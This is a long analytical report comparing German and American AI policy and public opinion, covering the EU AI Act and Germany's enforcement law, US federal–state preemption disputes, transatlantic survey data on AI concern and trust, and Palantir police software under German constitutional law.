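# German and American views of AI policy, and their effect on transatlantic cooperation

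## How Germany, the EU and the United States make AI policy

Germany and the United States both want to profit from artificial intelligence (AI) and contain its risks, but they make AI policy through very different institutions. Most of Germany's rules come from the European Union (EU). The German government negotiates them with the other member states, and German authorities enforce most of them. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the president, Congress and the states compete to set the rules. This difference matters when comparing national attitudes, because a German minister who dislikes an EU rule needs a majority in Brussels to change it, while an American president can change some policies by executive order.

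### Brussels writes the law, Berlin negotiates and enforces it

EU legislation starts with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, then have to agree on a text. According to the Council's official overview, *Artificial intelligence act*, the Commission proposed the EU's general law on AI in April 2021, the Council and Parliament reached a deal in December 2023, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024.

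Germany influences EU AI policy mainly through the Council, and it has not always pushed for caution. *German and U.S. Perspectives on AI Governance* (Cipierre, 2023) describes how Germany, France and Italy brought the AI Act talks to an impasse in November 2023. The three governments opposed any binding rules for foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT, and wanted voluntary self-regulation instead. The final AI Act still contains binding rules for these models.

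At that time Germany had no digital ministry. Six federal ministries, run by three parties that often disagreed in public, shared responsibility for AI. The present coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats has a Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation, which leads on AI under the Christian Democrat Karsten Wildberger. Security questions go to the National Security Council, a cabinet committee formed in August 2025. According to Table.Media's *National Security Council* (2025), the coalition wanted it to overcome "silo thinking" between departments and give more weight to digital threats. In June 2026 the Council decided to set up a German AI security institute, which the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) welcomed. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity agency, contributes technical expertise on attacks and defences.

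The AI Act applies directly in Germany, but the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, had to decide which authorities would enforce it. It did so in the AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act (KI-MIG), which it passed on 11 June 2026 (dpa-AFX, *Bundesnetzagentur soll KI überwachen*, 2026). The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, consented in July after an attempt to send the law to mediation failed (Pappelbaum, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*, 2026). KI-MIG took effect on 29 July 2026, about a year after the AI Act's governance rules began to apply.

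The law makes the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), best known as the regulator of telecoms and energy networks, Germany's main AI supervisor. The agency describes the arrangement as hybrid (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Companies in sectors that already have a supervisor keep it, so banks still answer to the financial regulator BaFin and broadcasters to the media authorities of the federal states. The Federal Network Agency covers the sectors that nobody supervised before, coordinates the other supervisors, takes complaints from the public and runs a "sandbox" in which small firms can test AI systems under supervision. According to the Bundestag's *Zuspruch für Bundesnetzagentur als KI-Marktüberwachungsbehörde* (2026), the bill also provided for an independent chamber inside the agency to supervise certain high-risk systems. It put the running costs at about €15.9 million a year for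 the federal administration and €33.1 million for the federal states.

Wildberger presented KI-MIG as business-friendly. When the cabinet adopted the bill in February, he promised "lean" supervision, and his ministry said it would keep pressing in Brussels for longer deadlines and less paperwork, according to the newspaper taz's *Kontrolle von KI-Anwendungen*. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) approved of the aim, but its *Cabinet Decision on the EU AI Regulation* (2026) also called on the authorities to use their discretion in favour of innovation and to end duplicate reporting. Neither the ministry nor the chamber asked for stricter rules than the EU's, and the coalition had promised not to add any.

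### What the AI Act contains

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It places no duties on spam filters but many on software that ranks job applicants. General-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for other products, have separate rules because their developers cannot know every use in advance. The table follows the European Commission's account of the Act after the July 2026 amendments, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

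| Category | Examples | What the Act requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work and in schools; live facial recognition by police in public places, with narrow exceptions | Nobody may sell or use such systems | February 2025; December 2026 for "nudification" apps |
| High-risk systems | CV-sorting, credit scoring, exam marking; AI in products such as lifts and toys | Risk assessment, sound data, activity logs, documentation, human oversight, cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
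| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with a machine; labelling certain AI-made content | 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The models behind ChatGPT or Claude | Transparency and copyright rules; developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

Supervision is divided in the same way. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and can demand documents, test a model, order corrections and impose fines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, although the 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a larger role in overseeing systems built on general-purpose models. A German firm that sells software for sorting job applications will deal with officials in Germany, while an American company that offers a frontier model (one of the most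 capable general models of its time) deals with officials in Brussels. The German government therefore has little direct power under the Act over the models that matter most to Germany's security.

The law firm CMS's *AI Act* (2025) puts the maximum fine for breaching the EU's high-risk or transparency rules at €15 million, and the Act itself provides for a percentage of worldwide turnover where that is higher. The €50,000 maximum in the German bill applies only to companies that fail to cooperate with the authorities or give them information.

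### President, Congress and states in Washington

American presidents have steered AI policy largely by executive order. Donald Trump signed one in February 2019 that told agencies to avoid needless regulation. Joe Biden's much longer order of October 2023 covered safety, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. Trump, back in office, signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. Executive orders bind federal agencies, and a later president can withdraw them. They cannot by themselves impose general duties on companies, as the AI Act does.

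US states can pass their own AI laws, and they have passed many. The tech trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California, New York and Illinois now have laws on the developers of frontier models. The industry has asked Washington to preempt state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill.

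With the December 2025 order, the president tried to get some of the same result without Congress. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund. The White House followed with a framework for legislation in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules can displace conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute, and EPIC argues that the administration lacks the power to override state AI laws.

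Federal pressure has affected state AI legislation despite its weak legal footing. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans. The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican like the president, and the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent. It then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary. In May, Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a milder one before any court had ruled on the suits against it by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

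Congress may yet decide how far states can regulate AI developers. The original version of the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the bill's Democratic co-author is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. They also expect that states may move faster than Congress.

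*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a panel in Washington on 1 December. The head of CCIA said there that the industry's real aim was a "harmonized national approach", since conflicting state rules weigh most on small firms. Fiefia answered that states can try out different rules while Congress fails to act. The AI Act was also meant to give a continental market a single rulebook, and American companies object mostly to its content.

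### Who builds the models, and what Germany has instead

As of late 2026, American companies, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most of the frontier models, and Chinese developers are their closest rivals. The EU's July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI acknowledges that frontier capabilities come mainly from outside the Union. Germany's strengths are in machinery, cars, factory data and the *Mittelstand*, its small and medium-sized firms, many of them highly specialised exporters. German policy therefore focuses at least as much on using AI in industry as on building general models.

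The German government is concerned about the country's position in AI. The task force that the National Security Council appointed in summer 2026 warned that the gap to the United States and China could keep widening, and that the next twelve to eighteen months would be decisive. dpa-AFX's *'Zeitfenster schließt sich bald'* (2026) lists the task force's targets for 2030, which include having at least 80 percent of large companies and 55 percent of small and medium-sized ones using AI.

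### "America innovates, Europe regulates"

*Artificial Divide* (Franke, 2021), an early paper on the transatlantic divide published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found that every national AI strategy in the EU dealt with ethics but very few dealt with geopolitics. Many EU policymakers hoped to sell "trustworthy AI" as a European speciality, much as they had hoped to do with data privacy. The US government wanted allies against China, but Europeans felt little urgency about China and measured themselves mainly against American companies.

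Franke also noted that if ethical AI is a goal for humanity, Europe should want the United States to adopt it too, but that American adoption would remove Europe's advantage if ethical AI is a selling point.

Cipierre held dozens of background conversations with officials, academics, companies and civil society groups in both countries in September and October 2023. China came up in almost every American interview and in none of the German ones. Cipierre suggests that her German contacts may have been preoccupied with the AI Act, then in its last stage of negotiation, in which case the difference would be temporary. It could also reflect German exporters' long dependence on the Chinese market, which would make it last. She also found much common ground. The uses that the EU planned to treat as high-risk closely resembled those that the Biden administration wanted its own agencies to handle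 with special care.

This leaves the hypothesis that Germany approaches AI through ethics and precaution, and America through innovation and rivalry with China. Franke wrote about Europe as a whole, and Cipierre spoke to people who work on policy, so neither could show that the German and American publics differ. If the hypothesis is right, German voters, companies and ministries should all be warier of AI than their American counterparts. German firms lobbying to loosen the AI Act would count against it, as would American voters demanding stricter rules.

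More recent writing is sceptical. *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, from the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a think tank, draws on a visit by three American state lawmakers, including Fiefia, to Paris and Brussels in December 2025. It argues that the AI Act can hardly explain Europe's lag when many of its provisions had not yet taken effect, and points to fragmented capital markets, energy costs, loss of talent and scarce computing power. The point about timing is a good one, but companies may still hold back because they expect the rules. The political scientist Andreas Jungherr, whose remarks appear in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic?* (2026), attributes the difference to elites. He says those in Washington are comfortable with new firms displacing old ones, while officials in Brussels and Berlin are more willing to regulate to protect established industries.

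Wildberger argued both for and against the slogan in a single speech, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger* (Wildberger 2026). Introducing KI-MIG in the Bundestag on 20 March 2026, he said that well-made EU rules could be an advantage for Germany as a business location, a hope Franke had described five years earlier. He also described a founder from Munich whose AI makes production processes up to 20 percent more efficient. He said her first customer was an American company because the legal framework in the United States was faster. This is one anecdote from a politician trying to persuade, but it shows how far the slogan has entered German politics as a complaint about Germany.

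### Digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or an economy to use and control key digital technology without depending on one foreign supplier or government. Franke found that the term was already widely used in 2021 for a programme to build up European capabilities, which was not officially aimed at the United States. A country can be sovereign in this sense without making everything at home. It can buy its AI models abroad if it has several suppliers, can switch between them at bearable cost and keeps control of its own data. It lacks this sovereignty if its hospitals and factories all run on one foreign model, even if the supplier is friendly.

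A Commission report quoted by the law firm King & Spalding likewise defines digital sovereignty as independence "while remaining open and connected to global networks". The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act of June 2026 would apply this idea by sorting providers into four levels of sovereignty and allowing American firms to compete in the lower two. Jungherr doubts that Europe can get much further than "managed interdependence", since its economy and security depend on American technology, while the United States relies on European talent.

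German ministers sometimes ask for more than that. In a speech on his ministry's first year, published by the Bundesregierung (2026), Wildberger said that Germany should build AI as well as use it, and that this would take its own rules, infrastructure and ecosystem. In November, the AI task force explained why, saying that a country that fails to build up the technology, talent and applications in time will depend on the decisions of others.

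## What Germans and Americans tell pollsters about AI

In 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, compared with 29 percent of Germans. Germans were also much more confident that their government could regulate AI. Surveys that put the same question to the public in both countries mostly contradict the picture of cautious Germans and enthusiastic Americans, which is based on interviews and strategy papers from people who work on policy.

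Fear of AI, the wish for regulation, trust in the regulator and trust in the foreign supplier are separate attitudes, though people often conflate them in political arguments about "what the public thinks of AI." Someone who fears AI may oppose new rules because she thinks the government would botch them. A German who happily uses ChatGPT every day may still not want his local hospital to depend on an American company.

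### The Pew survey of 2025

The best comparison is *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a report by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025. It interviewed Germans by telephone. For the United States it used a standing panel, which it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. In March, 3,605 Americans answered the questions on trust, and in June, 5,023 answered those on concern.

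Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people feel and offered three answers. It also asked how much they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. The table combines "a lot of trust" and "some trust" and shows the share expressing little or no trust in brackets.

| Answer | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 29% | 50% |
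| Equally concerned and excited | 53% | 38% |
| More excited than concerned | 17% | 10% |
| Trust own country to regulate AI | 70% (20%) | 44% (47%) |
| Trust the EU | 71% (21%) | 43% (40%) |
| Trust the United States | 33% (56%) | see own country |
| Trust China | 23% (65%) | 13% (76%) |

American opinion had barely changed by June 2026, when Pew found 52 percent mainly concerned about AI and 9 percent mainly excited. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports a median of 40 percent mainly concerned across 18 high-income countries, including Germany and the United States. Pew asked its questions about trust in 12 other countries that year, according to Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026), so its 2025 figures on trust remain its latest for Germans and Americans.

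### Fear of AI

Most Germans chose the middle answer in 2025, which makes the national difference harder to interpret. The difference remains among people who leaned one way or the other, of whom about 63 percent in Germany and 83 percent in the United States were mainly concerned.

American concern about AI rose early. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year on the market. The share has since stayed within two points of 52 percent, through a change of president and several generations of models.

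Concern about AI varies more with age in Germany than in the United States. Poushter and colleagues found that 20 percent of Germans under 35 were mainly concerned, compared with 35 percent of those aged 50 and over. In the United States the figures were 47 and 54 percent, so young Americans were more worried than older Germans. Young Americans have since become more worried and less excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*.

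Republicans and Democrats are almost equally concerned about AI. prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a repost of a Pew analysis, reports that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats hold this view. In earlier years, Republicans were more concerned than Democrats.

Only 37 percent of Germans told the market research company Ipsos (2026) that products and services using AI excited them, down from 45 percent a year earlier. Ipsos surveyed people online in 32 countries in March and April 2026, including about 1,000 in Germany and 1,000 in the United States. Nervousness among Germans also fell, from 46 to 41 percent, perhaps because people are getting used to the technology. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks dropped from 49 to 37 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data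 on AI, had recorded a 12-point rise in that share between 2022 and 2025, so the 2026 drop erased the entire gain.

Germans look even more cautious when asked about particular uses. In the Ipsos survey, 51 percent were comfortable with AI taking orders in a restaurant, but only 32 percent with AI diagnosing illness and 29 percent with AI helping to manage their money. For software that preselects job applicants, 24 percent were comfortable and 64 percent were not. For national security and defence, 27 percent were comfortable and 60 percent were not. Germany ranked at or near the bottom on almost all of these uses, often alongside Canada, France or the Netherlands.

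Americans are more pessimistic than Germans about what AI will do to the economy. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that, of the 32 publics surveyed, Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. Ipsos sees a pattern across English-speaking countries, with Canadians, Australians and Britons also more nervous and less excited than most. In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, 46 percent of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, against a median of 35 percent in high-income countries. Germans aren't hopeful about the economy either, and only 21 percent told Ipsos that AI would improve it. But only 16 percent of working Germans thought AI was likely to replace their own job within five years.

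The Americans who are enthusiastic about AI are mostly people who work on it. A 2024 Pew study cited by Stanford HAI compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Seventy-three percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 percent of the public. For the economy, the figures were 69 and 21 percent. German officials and companies deal mainly with the enthusiasts, which may be one reason why the image of Americans as enthusiastic about AI has lasted.

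### The wish for regulation

Americans who have an opinion on federal AI rules tend to want more of them. The academic Civic Health and Institutions Project surveyed all 50 states in 2025 and found that 41 percent of respondents feared federal regulation would not go far enough, while 27 percent feared it would go too far. According to Stanford HAI, fear of too little regulation was more common in every state. About a third of respondents were unsure, so the balance of opinion could shift.

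The partisan difference was again small. Democrats were more worried about too little regulation than too much by 45 to 27 percent, and Republicans by 40 to 28. The difference between age groups was much larger. Americans aged 65 and over were more worried about too little regulation by 51 to 16 percent, while those under 30 were almost evenly divided, at 38 to 35. Young Americans worry about AI nearly as much as older Americans do, but they are much less sure that they want the federal government to restrain it.

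*Our Life With AI* (2026), an Ipsos survey for Google, polled about 21,000 people in 21 countries, including Germany and the United States, in autumn 2025. It asked whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to protect industries through regulation. Stanford HAI reports that Germans preferred advances by 63 to 37 percent and Americans by 53 to 44, so Germans were less keen on regulation on this measure.

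However, the question presents regulation only as a way to protect threatened industries, so a respondent who cares about privacy or safety testing has no obvious answer. In addition, Germans already had the AI Act when they answered, while Americans had no comparable federal law, so Germans and Americans who wanted equally strict rules could differ on whether to add more. Germans do support some specific rules. In 2026, 75 percent told Ipsos that companies should have to disclose their use of AI.

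German politicians can use these results to support different policies. A minister who wants lighter rules can cite the 63 percent who put advances first, while defenders of the AI Act can cite the 71 percent who trust the EU to regulate. Given that level of trust, German manufacturers who want to loosen the Act cannot claim that most of the public distrusts Brussels on AI.

### Trust in the regulator

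Germans and Americans differ most on whether they trust their own country to regulate AI. In Pew's survey, 70 percent of Germans did and 20 percent did not, while Americans were split. In 2025, Ipsos asked people online whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. According to Stanford HAI, 49 percent did in Germany and 31 percent did in the United States, which was the lowest of the 30 countries surveyed. The average was 54 percent.

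The German figure is 21 points lower in the Ipsos survey than in Pew's, so it would be unwise to quote either as *the* level of German trust. The countries rank in the same order in both surveys, with a gap of 26 points in one and 18 in the other, so the ranking is much safer to rely on than the percentages.

Unlike concern about AI, trust in the United States to regulate it varies by party. Poushter and colleagues found that 54 percent of Republicans had this trust, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. The survey took place two months after Donald Trump's return to office, and in most countries supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people. The partisan gap may therefore reflect who was in the White House more than views of AI, and could reverse under a Democratic president.

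Germans are most sharply divided over whether to trust the EU to regulate AI. Of those with a favourable view of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), 43 percent trusted the EU to do so, compared with 78 percent of those with an unfavourable view. Pew found no wider gap for any other European right-wing populist party it listed. A stronger AfD could weaken German support for European AI rules even if opinions of the technology stayed the same.

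Germans who worried about AI tended to have less trust in their country to regulate it. Of those who were mainly excited about AI, 78 percent trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 56 percent of those who were mainly concerned, which is still a majority. Confidence in the authorities may make people less worried, or trusting people may give favourable answers to both questions. A single survey cannot separate these explanations.

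### Trust in the foreign supplier

Pew asked Germans about the United States as a regulator of AI, but not whether they would rely on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The first question is the closest substitute for the second, but a rough one, because a person can trust a company and distrust the government that has power over it. Both matter to German customers, since the American government can cut off their access, as it did in June 2026 when an export order blocked foreign users from Anthropic's newest models.

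By this measure, German trust was low well before the order. One German in three trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 56 percent did not. Among Germans who placed themselves on the left, 24 percent trusted the United States, compared with 41 percent of those on the right. AfD supporters trusted the United States more than other Germans did, and the EU less.

Germans trusted China only ten points less than the United States, at 23 percent to 33 percent. Among Americans, the gap between their own country and China was 31 points. Cipierre noticed in her interviews that American experts kept raising China and German experts did not, and the public seems to differ in a similar way. People under 35 trusted China somewhat more than older people did, at 29 percent in Germany and 19 percent in the United States.

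German distrust of the United States on AI regulation is not mutual. Forty-three percent of Americans trusted the EU to regulate AI, about as many as trusted their own government. Sixteen percent were unsure about the EU, which is unsurprising since many Americans seldom encounter it.

Germans and Americans also differ in how they see the wider relationship between their countries. Pew and the Körber-Stiftung, a foundation in Hamburg, regularly poll both publics about it. *German Views of the U.S.-Germany Relationship Turn Sharply Negative* (Poushter, Lippert and Hernandez Ramones, 2025) reported that most Americans still called the relationship good, though fewer than a year before, while German opinion had turned against it. Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026) found that fewer people abroad considered the United States a reliable partner than before,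 and that majorities viewed the country favourably in only seven of 36 nations.

These polls asked about the alliance as a whole, and respondents were probably thinking more about defence, tariffs and the president than about software. But Poushter and colleagues found that in every foreign country they surveyed, people with a favourable view of the United States were more likely to trust it on AI. Quarrels unrelated to AI are therefore likely to reduce German confidence in American AI governance.

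### What people do

More Germans use AI than trust it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. According to KPMG's *Between everyday life and concern* (2025), 66 percent of Germans used AI privately, at work or in their studies, but only 32 percent were willing to trust the information it produced. In the later Ipsos survey, 54 percent said they used AI tools even though they did not always trust them, and 76 percent said they checked the results.

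Although Germans are calmer about AI, they have not been faster to adopt it at work. heise online's *International comparison* reports from the Melbourne study that 42 percent of German employees deliberately used AI in their jobs, compared with 58 percent worldwide and about half in most of Europe and North America. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 38 percent of working Germans said that AI tools had saved them time at work in the past year, the lowest figure of any country surveyed and far below the average of 62 percent. These findings suggest looking to employers, training and the tools themselves, rather than popular fear, to explain Germany's slow uptake.

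Pew figures in Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) show that 49 percent of American adults had used a chatbot, up from 33 percent in 2024. Only 16 percent expected AI to be good for society, while 40 percent expected it to be bad. The 49 percent is not directly comparable with the German 66 percent, because the German figure is for "using AI", which covers far more than chatbots, and because the two surveys recruited people differently.

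American voters have also acted on their objections. On 3 November 2026 they voted on local ballot measures about data centres, the large computing sites on which AI models run. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states that would restrict construction. The industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

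These results are a poor measure of what voters think of AI itself. Opponents complained of electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and many would presumably object to any other plant that caused the same problems. The places that voted were also not a random sample, because measures usually reach the ballot where there is already a dispute. But the votes do show that Americans will obstruct the AI industry when it affects them directly, while their federal government wants to build quickly.

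### Translation, samples and response habits

Sampling error cannot explain the main differences. Germany and the United States differed by 21 points on Pew's question about concern. The margin of error for the American result was 1.6 points. Pew's samples abroad averaged nearly 1,200 people, which implies a margin of around three points before accounting for the survey's design.

Pew's interview method is a more serious problem. Germans were interviewed by telephone, while 4,842 of the 5,023 Americans who answered the question on concern did so online. People often give more agreeable answers to an interviewer than in an online survey. This may have raised Pew's figure for German trust somewhat, and could explain part of the gap between its 70 percent and the 49 percent that Ipsos found online. Ipsos surveyed both countries online and still found Germans more trusting than Americans, so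 the method is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the countries.

Translation affects some survey questions more than others. In its survey, Ipsos asks English-speaking respondents whether AI products make them "excited" and German-speaking respondents whether the products *begeistern* them. The German verb is closer to "fill with enthusiasm", so a person who finds a new product mildly interesting might agree in English and disagree in German. Comparing Germans' answers with those from a year earlier avoids this problem, so the eight-point fall in German excitement is better evidence than any ranking of Germany against the United States on the same question.

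People in some countries also tend to choose the middle of a scale, while others favour the ends, and Pew's "equally concerned and excited" option gives undecided people an easy answer. The choice of question can reverse the overall impression. In September 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert 2026) described pessimism about jobs and inequality across 37 countries. Five days later, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell 2026), a report for the polling company Gallup, found that optimism outweighed concern, also across 37 countries, although worry was high in the West.

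The Google survey, which showed Germans less keen on regulation than Americans, also has a weakness, because Ipsos recruited respondents differently in the two countries. Its American respondents came from KnowledgePanel, which recruits households at random. Its German respondents came from ordinary online panels and from "river sampling", which recruits people while they browse other websites. People who join surveys that way may be more at ease with technology than other Germans, which could explain part of the ten-point difference.

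## Palantir software in German policing and in the American military

Most Germans told Pew that they did not trust the United States to regulate AI, yet four German states have contracts with the American company Palantir for software that analyses police data. The US military uses a related Palantir product, Maven, to choose targets. Policing and war follow different rules in both countries, so the comparison is loose, but it shows how each country allows itself to use much the same technology.

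German critics of Palantir usually make two objections at once, which Kelber (2026) separates in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*. He argues that such systems shift power from citizens to the state, and from the democratically controlled state to private firms, in the worst case firms outside Europe. Buying German software would meet the second objection but not the first.

### What the software does

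Police information is stored in many separate systems, such as case files, the weapons register and residents' registration data. Palantir's software links them, so an officer can search them all at once and see connections between people, places and vehicles. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Umstrittene Polizeisoftware* describes an invented case from a presentation by Celonis, a German competitor. Police in Düsseldorf catch a man with drugs, search his details and find a link to a criminal group. A city map then shows other drug offences, and the officers look for recurring people and cars. They still have to check whether the cases are connected.

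About 1,700 officers in North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous German state, recently had access to the state's version of Palantir's software. Bavaria's version, VeRA, searches tens of millions of records in seconds, including data on witnesses as well as suspects, according to Abendzeitung's *NRW setzt auf Münchner Polizei-Software*. Since 2023 Palantir has also sold an add-on that connects language models to a customer's data, so users can ask questions in ordinary sentences.

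### From the census to police databases

The German legal objection is older than Palantir. The law for West Germany's planned 1983 census let officials compare people's answers with the civil registers and pass individual data to other authorities. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), the Federal Constitutional Court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's guarantees of personality and human dignity. In principle, each person decides who may have and use his or her data. The state may restrict this right only for an overriding public interest, through a clear and proportionate law with safeguards against abuse. The court accepted the census questions but struck down the comparison with the registers and most of the transfers.

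Forty years later, on 16 February 2023, the court applied this right to police software. Hesse and Hamburg had passed almost identically worded laws on automated data analysis. Hesse's police used theirs thousands of times a year through the hessenDATA platform, while Hamburg's had not yet used theirs. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights group, had challenged the Hamburg law in 2020, together with journalists, lawyers and law students.

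*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), a press release from the Federal Constitutional Court, explains that analysing stored data interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the software processes, including people who are not suspected of anything. The state can justify this interference because preventing serious crime is a legitimate aim and the software finds links that officers could not find as effectively by less intrusive means. How strict the conditions for the analysis must be depends on how intrusive it is.

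That depth depends on how the police first obtained the data and on the analysis itself. Material from a bugged home needs more protection than most, and the police may generally use data for a new purpose only if that purpose is about as weighty as the one that justified collecting them. The analysis can produce new knowledge about a person and come close to a full profile. Legislators can therefore allow a powerful tool in rare cases or a weaker one more widely.

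| What the law lets the software do | When the police may use it |
|---|---|
| Analyse large amounts of data with far-reaching methods | Only to protect particularly weighty interests, such as life, limb or liberty, and only if there is an identifiable danger to them |
| Analyse less data or use simpler methods, so that the intrusion is less serious | To protect interests of considerable weight from an identifiable danger; for the weightiest interests, a lower threshold may do |
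| Find only what officers could realistically find by hand, or flag dangerous places without producing personal information | Respecting the purpose for which the police collected the data may be enough |

The laws in Hesse and Hamburg let police use the powerful tool under loose conditions. They hardly limited the data police could analyse, and their wording covered self-learning systems and forecasts of how dangerous a person might be. Police only had to assess, case by case, that the analysis was necessary to prevent a listed offence, and the list included preparatory acts. The judges looked at what the laws permitted, so the states could not defend them on the grounds that unlimited analysis was technically impossible at the time.

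The court struck down the first alternatives in section 25a(1) of Hesse's police law and section 49(1) of Hamburg's, which allowed data analysis to prevent crimes. Both laws also allowed analysis to avert dangers to certain legal interests, but the court did not review that power because it found the complaints against it inadmissible. Hamburg's provision became void at once. Hesse could keep using its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest, but only where officers suspected a particularly serious crime based on specific facts and expected similar crimes. Officers also had to explain this in writing each time and leave out data from phone taps or informants.

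Police forces could thus keep the technology if their legislators wrote better laws. Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, announced on the day of the judgment that he would prepare a legal basis for VeRA, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). It is in dispute whether the newer laws are good enough. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, complain that legislators have made little use of the limits the court offered them, especially the choice of which databases to include. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, goes further and considers the laws unconstitutional even before an officer runs a search, because they let the police permanently merge data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders, with no time limits and no threshold for storing them. If he is right, tighter rules on searches will not make the laws constitutional.

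A complaint against Bavaria's rules has been before the Constitutional Court since 2025, according to *Während SAP eine Milliarde investiert, kaufen fünf Länder Palantir*, an article on the trade site Dr. Web. The federal government wants similar powers. On 30 April 2026 the cabinet adopted bills that would let the Federal Criminal Police Office and the federal police analyse large amounts of data with AI, compare biometric data with the open internet and train AI systems on police records. Civil rights groups objected that the bills required neither a judge's approval nor a human check of the results. According to Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, such tools are generally high-risk under the AI Act, so EU law will add further duties.

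### The quarrel over an American supplier

The political fight is largely about where the software comes from, although none of this law depends on that. In November 2026 North Rhine-Westphalia chose Celonis, from Munich, to replace Palantir when its contract ends in October 2027. Monroy (2026), in *One of four German states ends Palantir contract*, puts the cost of the Palantir contract at €39 million, and the state's interior ministry expects to pay less for the new software. Mona Neubaur, the state's Green economy minister, said that the police's ability to work must not depend on political decisions in Washington, according to taz's *Abkehr von Palantir*. Five months earlier, the US government had cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's newest models.

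The Christian Democratic interior minister, Herbert Reul, wanted a European supplier too, but promised investigators that he would not take the technology away from them. That promise troubles Tom Jennissen of the civil rights group Digital Society, who told the newspaper nd that the core problem was automated data processing and that things would not improve just because other companies did it.

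Palantir replied that German politicians confuse digital sovereignty with a supplier's German origin, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Polizeisoftware in NRW*. It also warned, without offering evidence, that citizens' safety might come to depend on "unproven applications", and demanded a comparison of performance although it had not bid for the contract. Palantir is partly right about sovereignty, because a German product that the police could not operate or inspect themselves would also leave them dependent. Celonis advertises customers' control of data, infrastructure and choice of AI models more than its German origin. But origin matters if a foreign government can put pressure on the supplier, and critics fear that American intelligence agencies could compel Palantir to disclose what its customers do.

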